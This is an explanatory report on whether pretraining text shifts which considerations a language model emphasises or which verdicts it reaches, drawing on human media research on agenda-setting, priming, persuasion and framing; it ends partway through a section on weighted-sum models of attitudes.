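# Does pretraining text change what a language model emphasises or what it concludes?

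## What text exposure could change in a language model

A large language model is a computer system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of text that includes news reports, essays, forum posts, code and reference works. Much of that text concerns questions on which people disagree. *Exposure* means the presence of a given kind of text in the corpus, or in what a person reads. Developers can raise or lower a model's exposure to crime reporting, for instance, which may change its answers to contested questions. It might give different reasons, take a different side, or do both.

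Suppose that a hate group has applied to hold a rally, and a town must decide whether to permit it. Here are three invented answers:

- "Yes. The right to speak and assemble covers groups that most residents despise."
- "Yes. Police can keep order more easily at a rally with an agreed time and route than at one nobody announced."
- "No. Free speech protects the group's opinions, but residents who stay indoors out of fear lose their own chance to speak."

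A *consideration* is a reason, value or fact that bears on a question, and a *verdict* is the side a single answer takes. The two answers in favour of the rally reach the same verdict but raise different considerations, free speech in one and public safety in the other. The refusal also raises free speech but reaches the opposite verdict.

Two further terms describe a model's habits over many answers. *Salience* is how readily and how prominently an issue or consideration comes up. Some selection is unavoidable. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) checked answers from eight models against lists of arguments for and against 28 proposals. No model covered more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average, even when allowed 1,000 words. A *stance* is a tendency to reach the same verdict across wordings and repeated answers, so a single verdict, such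 as one "yes" to the rally, is not enough to establish one.

### From a corpus to probabilities

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33. Models actually predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, developers start with a network whose internal numbers are random. They run passages from the corpus through it and adjust the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

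Frequent associations become probable because of what this procedure rewards. As Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, explains, pretraining minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A model with unlimited flexibility would reach the minimum by copying the corpus's own frequencies:

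probability of a token after a context = (times the token follows the context) ÷ (times the context occurs)

Suppose the words "the main issue at the rally is" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "speech" 60 times and by "safety" 20 times. A model that matched the corpus exactly would give these continuations probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. Adding 100 news stories with the same words, 80 continuing with "safety" and 10 with "speech", would raise the probability of "safety" to 0.50 and lower that of "speech" to 0.35. This shift can occur even if none of the added stories contains an opinion on whether the rally should go ahead.

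Real models only partly follow these frequencies. Izzo compared the Pythia models, an open family, with exact counts from their public training corpus. The match was almost perfect on 20% of a sample balanced by length and frequency, but the rest had a long tail of large gaps. The match was particularly poor for common contexts with many different continuations, and the opening of an argument about a disputed question may well be such a context. Most long prompts never occur word for word in any corpus, so a model has to generalise from similar passages.

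Simple associations still explain much of how language models predict words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different points in training. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the surrounding text. Associations based on meaning don't require a repeated phrase. In an experiment they cite, placing "airplane" before a sentence about wanting to become something raised the probability of "pilot". These results concern single words, though, and a verdict on a rally can depend on a whole paragraph of reasoning.

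Researchers usually report the natural logarithms of such probabilities, called *log-probabilities*. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have increasingly negative values. Log-probabilities are convenient because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, so the two words together have probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Their log-probabilities are −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08. Every extra token lowers the total, so a long answer scores below a short one even when both are equally natural, and a fair comparison has to adjust for length.

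The difference between two log-probabilities measures the ratio of the probabilities. When "safety" went from 0.20 to 0.50 in the invented corpus, its log-probability rose by 0.92, so the word became 2.5 times as likely. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence by checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next word. A researcher can use the same arithmetic to compare "permit" with "refuse" after the words "The town should". This measures the model's verdict without requiring a written answer, but it gives no information about the model's reasons.

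### Base models and later training

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. It may follow a question about a rally with an answer, a second question or the rest of an imagined newspaper article. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that base models often responded incoherently to political questionnaires, so their scores near the political centre may partly reflect noise.

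*Continued pretraining* trains a model further on a different corpus, still by predicting the next token. Developers usually call it *midtraining* when they plan it as a stage before the model becomes an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the term has no standard definition. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

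*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often on preferences and rewards. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes one common method, in which developers adjust the model to produce answers that score well with a second model, the reward model. The K2 Team trained its largest model with reinforcement learning, which favours behaviour that earns a reward, in five areas: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining when appropriate. None of these areas is about political or moral disputes, but training a model to follow instructions or to decline can still affect how it handles such disputes.

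Continued pretraining is a much cheaper way to study exposure than pretraining a large model twice. A researcher can copy one base model, train one copy on stories about free speech and the other on stories about public order, and keep everything else the same. Differences between the copies then come from the text, apart from random variation in training. Post-training both copies may preserve these differences or remove them.

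### Why one model gives different answers

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program then chooses one. In *sampling*, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs of the same question can therefore differ from the first word. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens.

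The start of an answer affects the rest because the model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own output. If an answer to the rally question opens with the danger of violence, this affects the probability that it ends in a refusal. If it opens with "Yes", the reasons that follow will tend to support yes. Whichever comes first, the reasons or the verdict, can therefore influence the other.

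Variation depends on the model and the task. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about responsibility in healthcare ten times under each condition. The typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question. The answers were ratings on five- or seven-point scales, so two different answers could still fall on the same side. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports almost perfect consistency over ten runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at a low temperature, and clearly less for GPT-5.4-mini. Chance has more opportunity to affect the outcome of a whole conversation. When *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) repeated conversations between a model and a simulated user under identical settings,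 the judged verdict was the same 79.1% of the time.

Wording adds to the variation in a model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) counts a reversal whenever replacing one politically contested term with another moves a model's answer across the neutral midpoint. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) accounted for variation from both wording and sampling. They put each political statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They assigned a stance near zero to a model that agreed and disagreed about equally often.

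### The hypothesis and its two rivals

The hypothesis is that changing the pretraining text mainly affects which considerations appear in a model's answers and has little effect on its verdicts. This is a claim about the relative size of the two effects, so a small change in verdicts would not refute it.

One rival explanation is that verdicts change directly. A model trained on many texts opposed to such rallies may refuse more often while raising the same considerations as before. The other is that verdicts change because considerations do: the model mentions public safety more often, and refuses more often because public safety tends to count against the rally in its answers. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, found a similar effect in people. They showed participants one of two news stories about a Ku Klux Klan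 rally. Participants who saw the rally presented as a free-speech issue expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who saw it presented as a disruption of public order, and the stories appeared to work by changing how important public order seemed. A change of emphasis need not change the verdict, however, because a consideration can support either side, as in the invented answer about police planning, which cites public safety in favour of the permit.

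In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask a model the rally question 100 times, train it further on stories about disorder at rallies, and then ask the question another 100 times. The counts below are invented.

| | Mainly free speech | Mainly public safety | Verdict "permit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 70 | 30 | 63 |
| After, if the hypothesis holds | 30 | 70 | 62 |
| After, if verdicts change directly | 70 | 30 | 47 |
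| After, if verdicts change because considerations do | 30 | 70 | 47 |

If the hypothesis held, a researcher who counted only verdicts would see almost no effect and would miss a large change in what people read when they consult the model. The researcher also couldn't tell the two rivals apart. Counting considerations as well separates these cases, though the last row still leaves some doubt, since the new stories could have changed considerations and verdicts independently.

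The existing evidence is mixed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced phrases in the moral reasoning of OLMo 2, an open model, back to its training text, and found more matches in the reasoning and explanations than in the final decisions. That fits the hypothesis that pretraining text changes what a model emphasises more than what it concludes, but decisions are often only a few words long, so they contain little text to match.

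Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues between the stances in training corpora and those of the models trained on them, which appears to favour the rival accounts. They describe the link as associative and do not claim that changing a corpus would change a model's stances. The pretraining corpora were also so similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's stances would probably match those in a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as those in its own.

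In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, on coronavirus coverage from different news outlets. They then measured how much the probability of words such as "necessary" changed in a sentence about closing businesses. These changes had a correlation of 0.458 with the survey answers of each outlet's audience, compared with 0.274 for the original BERT's probabilities. Exposure therefore changed the probability of words that express a verdict. The study did not measure which considerations the models emphasised, so both answers to this report's question remain possible.

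Tests that count words carry the opposite risk, because their results can suggest a change of side when only the emphasis has changed. Rozado compared text from language models with phrases that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. Many of these phrases name a topic without indicating a side, since a speaker can discuss gun violence and oppose every new restriction on guns. Rozado checked the method on a million news articles and found a correlation of 0.80 between outlets' use of the phrases and independent ratings of their political leaning. That is good evidence for news outlets, where choice of topic and political side usually go together, but further training on a selected corpus could separate the two in a model. After training on many stories about disorder at rallies, a model might mention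 public order in most of its answers and still recommend granting the rally permit, with more police.

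## Agenda-setting, priming and persuasion in human audiences

Media researchers distinguished topics from opinions long before language models existed. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave them a lasting starting point in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963), where he remarked that the press often fails to tell people what to think but succeeds remarkably well in telling them what to think about. On this view, news coverage strongly affects which issues occupy people and has much less effect on the opinions they reach.

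The claim about opinions reflected two decades of research. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, recount how American social scientists began studying propaganda because they were alarmed by fascism and the reach of radio. They expected to find a public that was easily misled, but found that political messages mostly reinforced people's existing preferences. Any influence that coverage did have might come from its choice of subjects.

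### News coverage and public priorities

*Agenda-setting* is the effect of media coverage on which issues an audience thinks are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first empirical study of it in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television news available in the town gave to each issue. Across five main issues, the voters' priorities and the media's had a correlation of about 0.97.

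A correlation this high is still weak evidence that coverage caused the voters' concerns. Journalists may write about what already worries their readers, and a war or a riot will concern both. The correlation also describes voters as a group, so individual voters may not share the media's priorities. Suppose 60% of coverage concerned foreign policy and 40% concerned crime. If 60 of a town's 100 voters cared only about foreign policy and the other 40 only about crime, the town would match the coverage perfectly, although no single voter had the media's priorities.

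Later researchers repeated the comparison in many places. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 studies and puts most of the correlations at 0.50 or higher. The correlations range from 0.39 for a mayoral election in Machida, Japan, to 0.90 for the main local newspaper in Pamplona, Spain. Luo and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 67 studies found an average correlation of about 0.49, which is substantial but far weaker than the one in Chapel Hill.

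Some of these studies followed coverage and opinion over time, which makes it easier to check whether both were responding to events. *Agenda-Setting Research*, by Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, describes one case from Texas. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. Public concern correlated with newspaper coverage at 0.70, and slightly more strongly, at 0.78, with stories that presented crime as a threat to ordinary people. Crime itself can't explain the rise in concern, but politicians' speeches might have driven both the coverage and the worry.

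The effect also depends on the issue and the audience. Weaver and colleagues find it most consistently for issues that most people don't meet in daily life, such as foreign policy. McCombs reports that it is stronger among people with a greater "need for orientation", meaning that they find a subject relevant and feel uncertain about it. For television news, the correlation was 0.05 among people with a low need, 0.41 among those with a moderate need and 0.55 among those with a high need. Heavy coverage doesn't always have this effect. McCombs cites the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which most Americans declined to treat as relevant to the president's performance in office. The University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) describes research in 16 countries that linked the strength of agenda-setting to economic development and press freedom.

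Researchers have extended agenda-setting from issues to their attributes, the features of a person or problem that coverage mentions. This is close to asking which considerations people raise. In a study of the 1994 Taipei mayoral election, which Weaver and colleagues summarise, the qualities that newspapers emphasised in each candidate, such as experience or leadership, became prominent in voters' descriptions. Whether voters judged those qualities favourably depended more on their age, party, education and ethnicity than on their exposure to the media, which fits Cohen's remark. A study of the 1995 local elections in Pamplona suggests the opposite. For parliamentary candidates, the two newspapers' choice of attributes correlated with the public's descriptions at 0.57 and 0.27, while their favourable or unfavourable tone correlated at 0.66 and 0.86. Readers may have picked up the tone or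 chosen newspapers whose tone they already liked.

### Experiments with altered newscasts

Iyengar and colleagues controlled what people watched to test for a causal effect. They recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements and paid them $20 each to watch the evening news at Yale on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were watching the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had inserted real stories from older newscasts. In November 1980, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defences, totalling 18 minutes, and 15 others saw no defence stories. In February 1981, the researchers compared three groups of 14 or 15 people. Each group's newscasts emphasised one of three subjects (defence, pollution or inflation) and left out the other two.

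Participants answered questions about eight national problems before the first broadcast and again a day after the last one. In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth place to second among viewers of the defence stories and did not move in the control group. In the second, pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw pollution stories, and defence from sixth to fourth among those who saw defence stories. The inflation stories made no detectable difference. Participants had already scored inflation at an average of 18.5 out of a maximum of 20, so it had little room to rise.

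These experiments showed that coverage can change viewers' priorities, at least for a day, but it is less clear whether they isolated the effect of emphasis. The defence stories reported obsolete equipment, poorly educated recruits and Soviet superiority, so a viewer who came to believe that the country was vulnerable would have had a good reason to rank defence higher. The importance score also combined four questions, including a policy question about whether the federal government should do more about the problem even if that meant raising taxes. Some of what the researchers counted as agenda-setting may therefore have been a change of opinion.

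They also tried to find out how the effect worked. Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not shift their priorities more, but those who mentally argued against the stories shifted less. The number of counterarguments viewers listed had a correlation of −0.40 with their increase in concern. One viewer called a report on toxic waste overdone because the reporter had no evidence linking the waste to lung disease. People who knew more about politics produced more counterarguments, so the least informed viewers shifted their priorities the most.

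### How priming can change a verdict

*Priming* occurs when news coverage affects which issues people use to judge a leader or a policy. Weaver and colleagues trace the idea to a 1975 study of Watergate coverage, which included speculation that the news might supply the topics on which people evaluate candidates.

An invented example shows why priming matters. A voter rates a president's handling of the economy at 70 out of 100 and of defence at 30, and the voter's overall approval is a weighted average of the two. At first the economy has a weight of 0.7 and defence 0.3, so approval is 58. After weeks of stories about defence, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, and approval falls to 46 even though neither rating has changed.

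| | Economy rating | Defence rating | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coverage | 70 × 0.7 = 49 | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | 58 |
| After the coverage | 70 × 0.4 = 28 | 30 × 0.6 = 18 | 46 |

If the voter approves of presidents who score above 50, the voter now disapproves of this one, even though the ratings of the president's economic record (70) and defence record (30) have not changed. The change in the score equals the shift in weight multiplied by the difference between the ratings, here 0.3 × (30 − 70) = −12. Priming therefore has no effect when the two ratings are equal, and it helps a president when coverage moves to a subject on which the voter rates that president more highly.

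*Persuasion* changes an opinion by changing beliefs or evaluations rather than their weights. With the original weights, persuasion could have produced the same fall to 46 by lowering the voter's economic rating from 70 to about 53. A poll measuring only overall approval could not show whether the rating or the weights had changed.

Iyengar and colleagues looked for priming by asking participants to rate Jimmy Carter's performance on each problem and as president overall. If defence has more weight in a group's judgments, people who think badly of Carter's defence record should also think badly of Carter in general, so the two ratings should have a higher correlation. The second experiment produced these correlations, after an adjustment for party identification:

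| Issue | Viewers whose news emphasised it | Viewers whose news left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

In the inflation row, viewers may have given inflation more weight when judging Carter, even though the inflation stories had not made them rate it as more important. The groups were tiny, however. With 15 people, a measured correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. In the first experiment, the result for ratings of Carter's competence went in the opposite direction to the one priming predicts, with a correlation of 0.03 among viewers of the defence stories and 0.58 among the others.

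McCombs describes a larger case outside the laboratory, the Persian Gulf War. Heavy television coverage of the war led Americans to name it more often than any other issue as the country's most important problem. Over the same period, the basis of President George H. W. Bush's popularity shifted from the economy towards foreign policy.

### Learning that looks like priming

A rising correlation between people's views on an issue and their support for a candidate can have causes other than priming. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argues that much apparent priming is learning followed by opinion change. Coverage of an issue informs some people where the parties or candidates stand on it, and these people then often adopt the position of the side they already prefer.

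Suppose that 50 voters support candidate A and 50 support candidate B, and that 25 people in each camp favour a trade agreement, so opinions on the agreement have no correlation with the vote. Voters then learn from news coverage that A opposes the agreement and B supports it. Ten of A's supporters turn against it, and ten of B's supporters start to favour it. Now 35 of A's 50 supporters oppose the agreement, compared with 15 of B's, and the correlation between opinion and vote has risen from 0 to 0.4. The correlation rose because 20 people changed their minds about trade while nobody changed their vote, but it looks as if trade has become more important to voters.

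Panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, can separate these explanations. If coverage primes an issue, the opinions people held on it before the coverage should start to predict their votes better. In the trade example they would not, because the earlier opinions were split evenly in both camps and the votes stayed the same. Lenz used panel data to re-examine four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming, and found little evidence of priming in any of them.

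This objection matters for Cohen's remark because it reverses the effect of coverage. Under priming, people keep their opinions on the issues and may change their verdict on a candidate, whereas in Lenz's account they keep their verdict on the candidate and change their opinion on the issue. If Lenz is right, coverage can change what people think by reporting where their own party stands, without offering any argument.

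Matthews (2017) replied in *Issue Priming Revisited* that Lenz had largely left out the people most likely to respond to priming. Lenz's analyses mostly excluded anyone who, in at least one interview, did not name a major party as their choice. Many undecided voters fall into that group, and a person without a preferred party has no party position to adopt. After adding the excluded respondents back, Matthews found clear evidence of priming in data from six national elections. The two results are compatible, because committed voters may mostly learn their party's position while uncommitted voters change the weight they give to an issue.

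The strength of existing opinions may also matter. In *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014), Tesler argues that new information tends to prime settled attitudes and change unsettled ones. A person who has held the same view on abortion for decades is unlikely to drop it after a month of news, but may start choosing candidates based on it. The same person may have no firm view on a trade agreement and adopt a party's position.

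Projection is another possible explanation that rivals priming, alongside Lenz's. In projection, voters who like a president assume that the president is handling the issue in the news well. Hart and Middleton (2014), in *Priming Under Fire*, ran a survey experiment to distinguish priming from projection. They found that views on the issue affected overall approval, and not the reverse. This supports priming over projection, but it doesn't test Lenz's explanation.

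### Fox News and the 2000 election

The priming studies concern judgments of leaders, where changing the weights is enough to change the result. The other half of Cohen's remark is the broader claim that the press rarely changes what people think at all. DellaVigna and Kaplan tested this claim with election results in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). The conservative Fox News Channel began broadcasting in October 1996 and reached about 20% of American towns by the November 2000 election. Whether a town received it depended largely on which cable company served the town and when that company had signed a contract, so neighbouring towns with similar voters differed in their access.

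DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that received Fox News than in similar towns that did not. They found no sign that the Fox towns were already moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel was available. They estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide. This effect is small next to the overall swing of 3.5 points in their sample, but it was probably decisive in an election as close as that of 2000.

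An average over a whole town understates the effect on viewers, because most residents did not watch Fox News and many who did were already Republicans. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore calculated a persuasion rate, the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel convinced to vote Republican. This rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. In one of their samples, 16.6% of people reported watching the channel at some point in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least one full half-hour of viewing in a diary. The broader definition gives a persuasion rate of 3% to 8%, and the narrower one gives 11% to 28%.

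These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the media have almost no effect on verdicts. But they don't show how the votes changed, and the term "persuasion rate" can mislead. Some viewers may have changed their beliefs about the candidates, while others may have started to judge candidates on issues that favoured Republicans, which would be priming. Turnout also rose, particularly in more Democratic districts, so part of the effect came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home and who needn't have changed any opinion.

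Fox News raised the Republican share in Senate races by 0.7 percentage points, although it didn't cover most of those candidates directly. The effect was not significantly larger in New York, where the channel covered Hillary Clinton's race heavily. So favourable reporting on particular candidates can't fully explain the effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan infer a general ideological shift, but a change in which issues voters thought about could also have helped Republicans in every race.

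### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

An experiment can help show how media influences people by asking about their priorities, beliefs and opinions separately. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid regular Fox News viewers to watch its rival CNN for a month. According to Fortune (2022), the 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% were Republicans. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that 304 of them were randomly chosen to be offered payment, and the other 459 served as a control group.

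In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla say they paid participants $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week between 31 August and 25 September 2020. To make sure that people watched, they paid only those who passed quizzes about the programmes. On average, these participants answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. The extra hours of CNN also reduced the time they spent watching Fox News.

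That month, CNN concentrated on the coronavirus and the integrity of the election, while Fox News concentrated on race and protests. Broockman and Kalla's working paper, quoted in Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers*, distinguishes three ways such a difference could affect an audience. The first is agenda-setting. The second is framing, which here means emphasising certain considerations within an issue. The third is *partisan coverage filtering*, in which a channel reports facts that favour its side and omits those that don't.

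Selective omission of this kind can mislead people without any false statements. Suppose a president makes five good decisions and five bad ones, and a channel reports all five good ones but only one of the bad. A viewer who treats the reports as a fair sample will conclude that five in six decisions were good, when only half were. The channel has only selected what to cover, as in agenda-setting, but it has changed what the viewer believes about the president's record. In the terms used here, that is persuasion, because a rating has changed, not just its weight.

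In the experiment, watching CNN changed participants' priorities. They rated the coronavirus as more important relative to the harm done by protests. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they were 11 points less likely to think that the president should focus on violent protesters before the coronavirus. Their beliefs also changed. They were less likely to think that Donald Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions at its rallies, and 6 points more likely to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. Their support for voting by mail rose by 7 points. CNN had called mail-in voting largely secure while Fox News called it highly vulnerable to fraud, so this change probably reflects contradictory claims as well as omissions.

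Broader loyalties hardly changed. Ratings of Trump on a "feeling thermometer", which measures warmth towards a person, fell by 3 points, while party identification and attitudes on race, climate change and policing did not change. Broockman and Kalla also found no effect on how participants voted in November, but their samples were too small to rule out a small effect. If about 90% of both groups had voted for Trump, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly four points, before any adjustment for participants' earlier opinions. An effect the size of the one DellaVigna and Kaplan found across whole towns would have been far too small to detect.

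The pattern partially supports Cohen's remark, because priorities and beliefs about current events changed more than political allegiance. But support for voting by mail, which is a judgement about policy, changed about as much as several of the factual beliefs. The experiment also can't show how much each mechanism contributed, because switching channels changed the subjects, the emphasis and the facts at the same time. To isolate agenda-setting, researchers would need to change the amount of coverage while holding its content constant, which is difficult even in principle because people who hear more about a subject, such as the pandemic, also learn more about it.

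### Studies that found little change in opinion

Other experiments with partisan news have found smaller effects. In *The Consequences of Online Partisan Media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues studied 1,037 members of an American survey panel who let them record their web visits. During the 2018 congressional election campaign, the researchers offered participants incentives to change their browser's home page and the sources they followed on social media. One group saw more of the conservative Fox News site and another saw more of the left-leaning HuffPost. The changes in participants' reading lasted at least eight weeks, and their knowledge of recent events briefly increased. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers found little evidence of a direct effect on opinions or on feelings towards the parties.

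The treatments differed greatly in strength. A person can leave a browser's home page within a second of opening it, while Broockman and Kalla's participants watched nearly six hours of CNN a week and had to pass quizzes on it. DellaVigna and Kaplan measured the effect of a channel that had been available in some towns for years. If a weak treatment produces no detectable change in opinion, a strong one might still produce one. Iyengar and colleagues similarly argued that the small effects found in the 1940s and 1950s came from short-term exposure and might understate the effect of years of repetition.

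One effect on attitudes did last in the home-page experiment. Participants in both groups still trusted the mainstream media less a year later. Broockman and Kalla also found that, after watching CNN, participants were more inclined to doubt that Fox News would report something bad about Trump. Judgments about sources are opinions too, and they may affect which messages people believe in future. A study that asks only about candidates and policies can easily miss them.

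### Zaller's model of opinion

All of these studies assume that people already have opinions, which the news may or may not change. The political scientist John Zaller questioned that assumption in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He started from a familiar problem in survey research, that many people give different answers to the same political question a few months apart, even when nothing relevant has happened. He argued that on most issues, most people hold a collection of often contradictory considerations and put together an answer when someone asks, rather than storing a finished opinion.

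The theory is called the receive-accept-sample model, after its three steps. People *receive* a message if they encounter and understand it, which is more likely if they pay more attention to politics. They *accept* it as a consideration unless they recognise that it conflicts with their values or loyalties. Attentive people are better at recognising such conflicts, so they resist more. When asked a question, people *sample* the considerations that come to mind most easily, usually those they have thought about recently, and answer according to the balance among them.

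The first two steps imply that attention has opposite effects on persuasion:

probability that a message changes someone's considerations = (probability of receiving it) × (probability of accepting it once received)

In an invented example, the probability of hearing an argument and accepting it might be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for inattentive people, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for moderately attentive people and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for very attentive people. Moderately attentive people change most because they hear enough news to learn its arguments but have few ready objections.

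This product helps reconcile some of the results above. In the New Haven experiments everyone sat through the broadcasts, so reception hardly varied and viewers differed mainly in resistance. The least knowledgeable viewers should then move most, which is what Iyengar and colleagues found. Outside the laboratory, people who find an issue irrelevant pay little attention to news about it, which fits the weak agenda-setting that McCombs reports for them. Broockman and Kalla raised reception with money and quizzes, and much of what their participants heard was new to them because Fox News had left it out. People can't easily resist a fact when they have never heard counterarguments to it. Guess and colleagues placed news in front of people but couldn't make them read it, so reception may have stayed low.

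The sampling step blurs Cohen's contrast. Suppose a resident has ten considerations about the rally in the opening example, six in favour of a permit and four against. Three come to mind at random, with repeats allowed, and the resident answers with the majority. If each consideration recalled has a probability *p* of favouring the permit, the resident answers "permit" with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is about 0.65 when *p* = 0.6.

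If a week of news about disorder makes each of the four opposing considerations twice as likely to come to mind, they count as eight against six. *p* then falls to 6/14, or about 0.43, and the chance of answering "permit" falls to 0.39. The resident has not learned or rejected anything, but will now usually oppose the permit because the news has changed which considerations come to mind most often.

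Persuasion can produce the same result. If the news instead gives the resident four new arguments against the rally, and the resident accepts them all, the resident again has six considerations in favour and eight against, and the chance of "permit" is again 0.39. Researchers who recorded only the answer could not tell which of the two effects Cohen distinguished had occurred.

The distinction remains in the model as the difference between recalling an old consideration and acquiring a new one. Researchers can look for it in what people say. Zaller and Stanley Feldman asked survey respondents what had come to mind as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides of an issue, and the balance of their remarks predicted their answers. If coverage supplies new arguments, people should start mentioning them, whereas if it only makes old ones easier to recall, people should mention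 familiar arguments more often.

How long an effect lasts is another clue. Considerations that the news only brought to mind should fade once the coverage stops, while arguments that people accepted can last longer. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that many effects of watching CNN seem to have faded after the payments ended. This might be because the coverage had mostly changed what came to mind, or because most participants had gone back to Fox News, which would have given them new considerations on the other side.

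## How framing changes opinions

In Zaller's model, a person's answer depends on which considerations come to mind when they are asked. Research on *framing* studies how a text affects those considerations and whether the reader's opinion changes as a result. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a widely used definition with two parts, selection and salience. A writer selects certain features of a subject and makes them prominent, so that the text favours a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy.

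Entman's example was American news about foreign civil wars during the Cold War. Reports treated these wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. Selection determines whether something appears in a text, and salience is how noticeable the text makes it, for instance through a headline or repetition. Omission matters too, because readers can't consider the rebels' grievances if no report mentions them.

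Entman's definition allows a frame to recommend a remedy, so a frame can contain a conclusion as well as an emphasis. Studying whether emphasis alone changes conclusions requires a narrower definition.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

*Equivalence framing* presents the same information in different but logically equivalent words. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same result was described as 400 people dying.

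*Emphasis framing* stresses some considerations on an issue over others. One newspaper might present a hate group's rally as a test of free speech, and another as a threat to public order. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they are not logically equivalent. Most political framing takes this form because few political arguments have a logically equivalent counterpart. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, calls it issue framing and adds that people in political debates are unlikely to limit themselves to rewording identical information.

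A person who changes programmes because "saved" has become "die" seems to be making a mistake, but one who turns against the rally after reading about public order may have remembered something relevant. Even the change in the disease example may be reasonable, since a listener may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which leaves the fate of the other 400 open. In their review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

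### Attitudes as weighted sums

Framing researchers often use the *expectancy-value model*, which they took from psychology, to specify what a frame might change. It treats an attitude as a sum over considerations:

attitude = (evaluation₁ × weight₁) + (evaluation₂ × weight₂) + …

Each evaluation is a score for how good or bad a proposal seems on one consideration. Each weight is that consideration's share of the overall judgement, so the weights add up to 1. The person favours the proposal if the weighted sum of the evaluations is positive and opposes it if the sum is negative.

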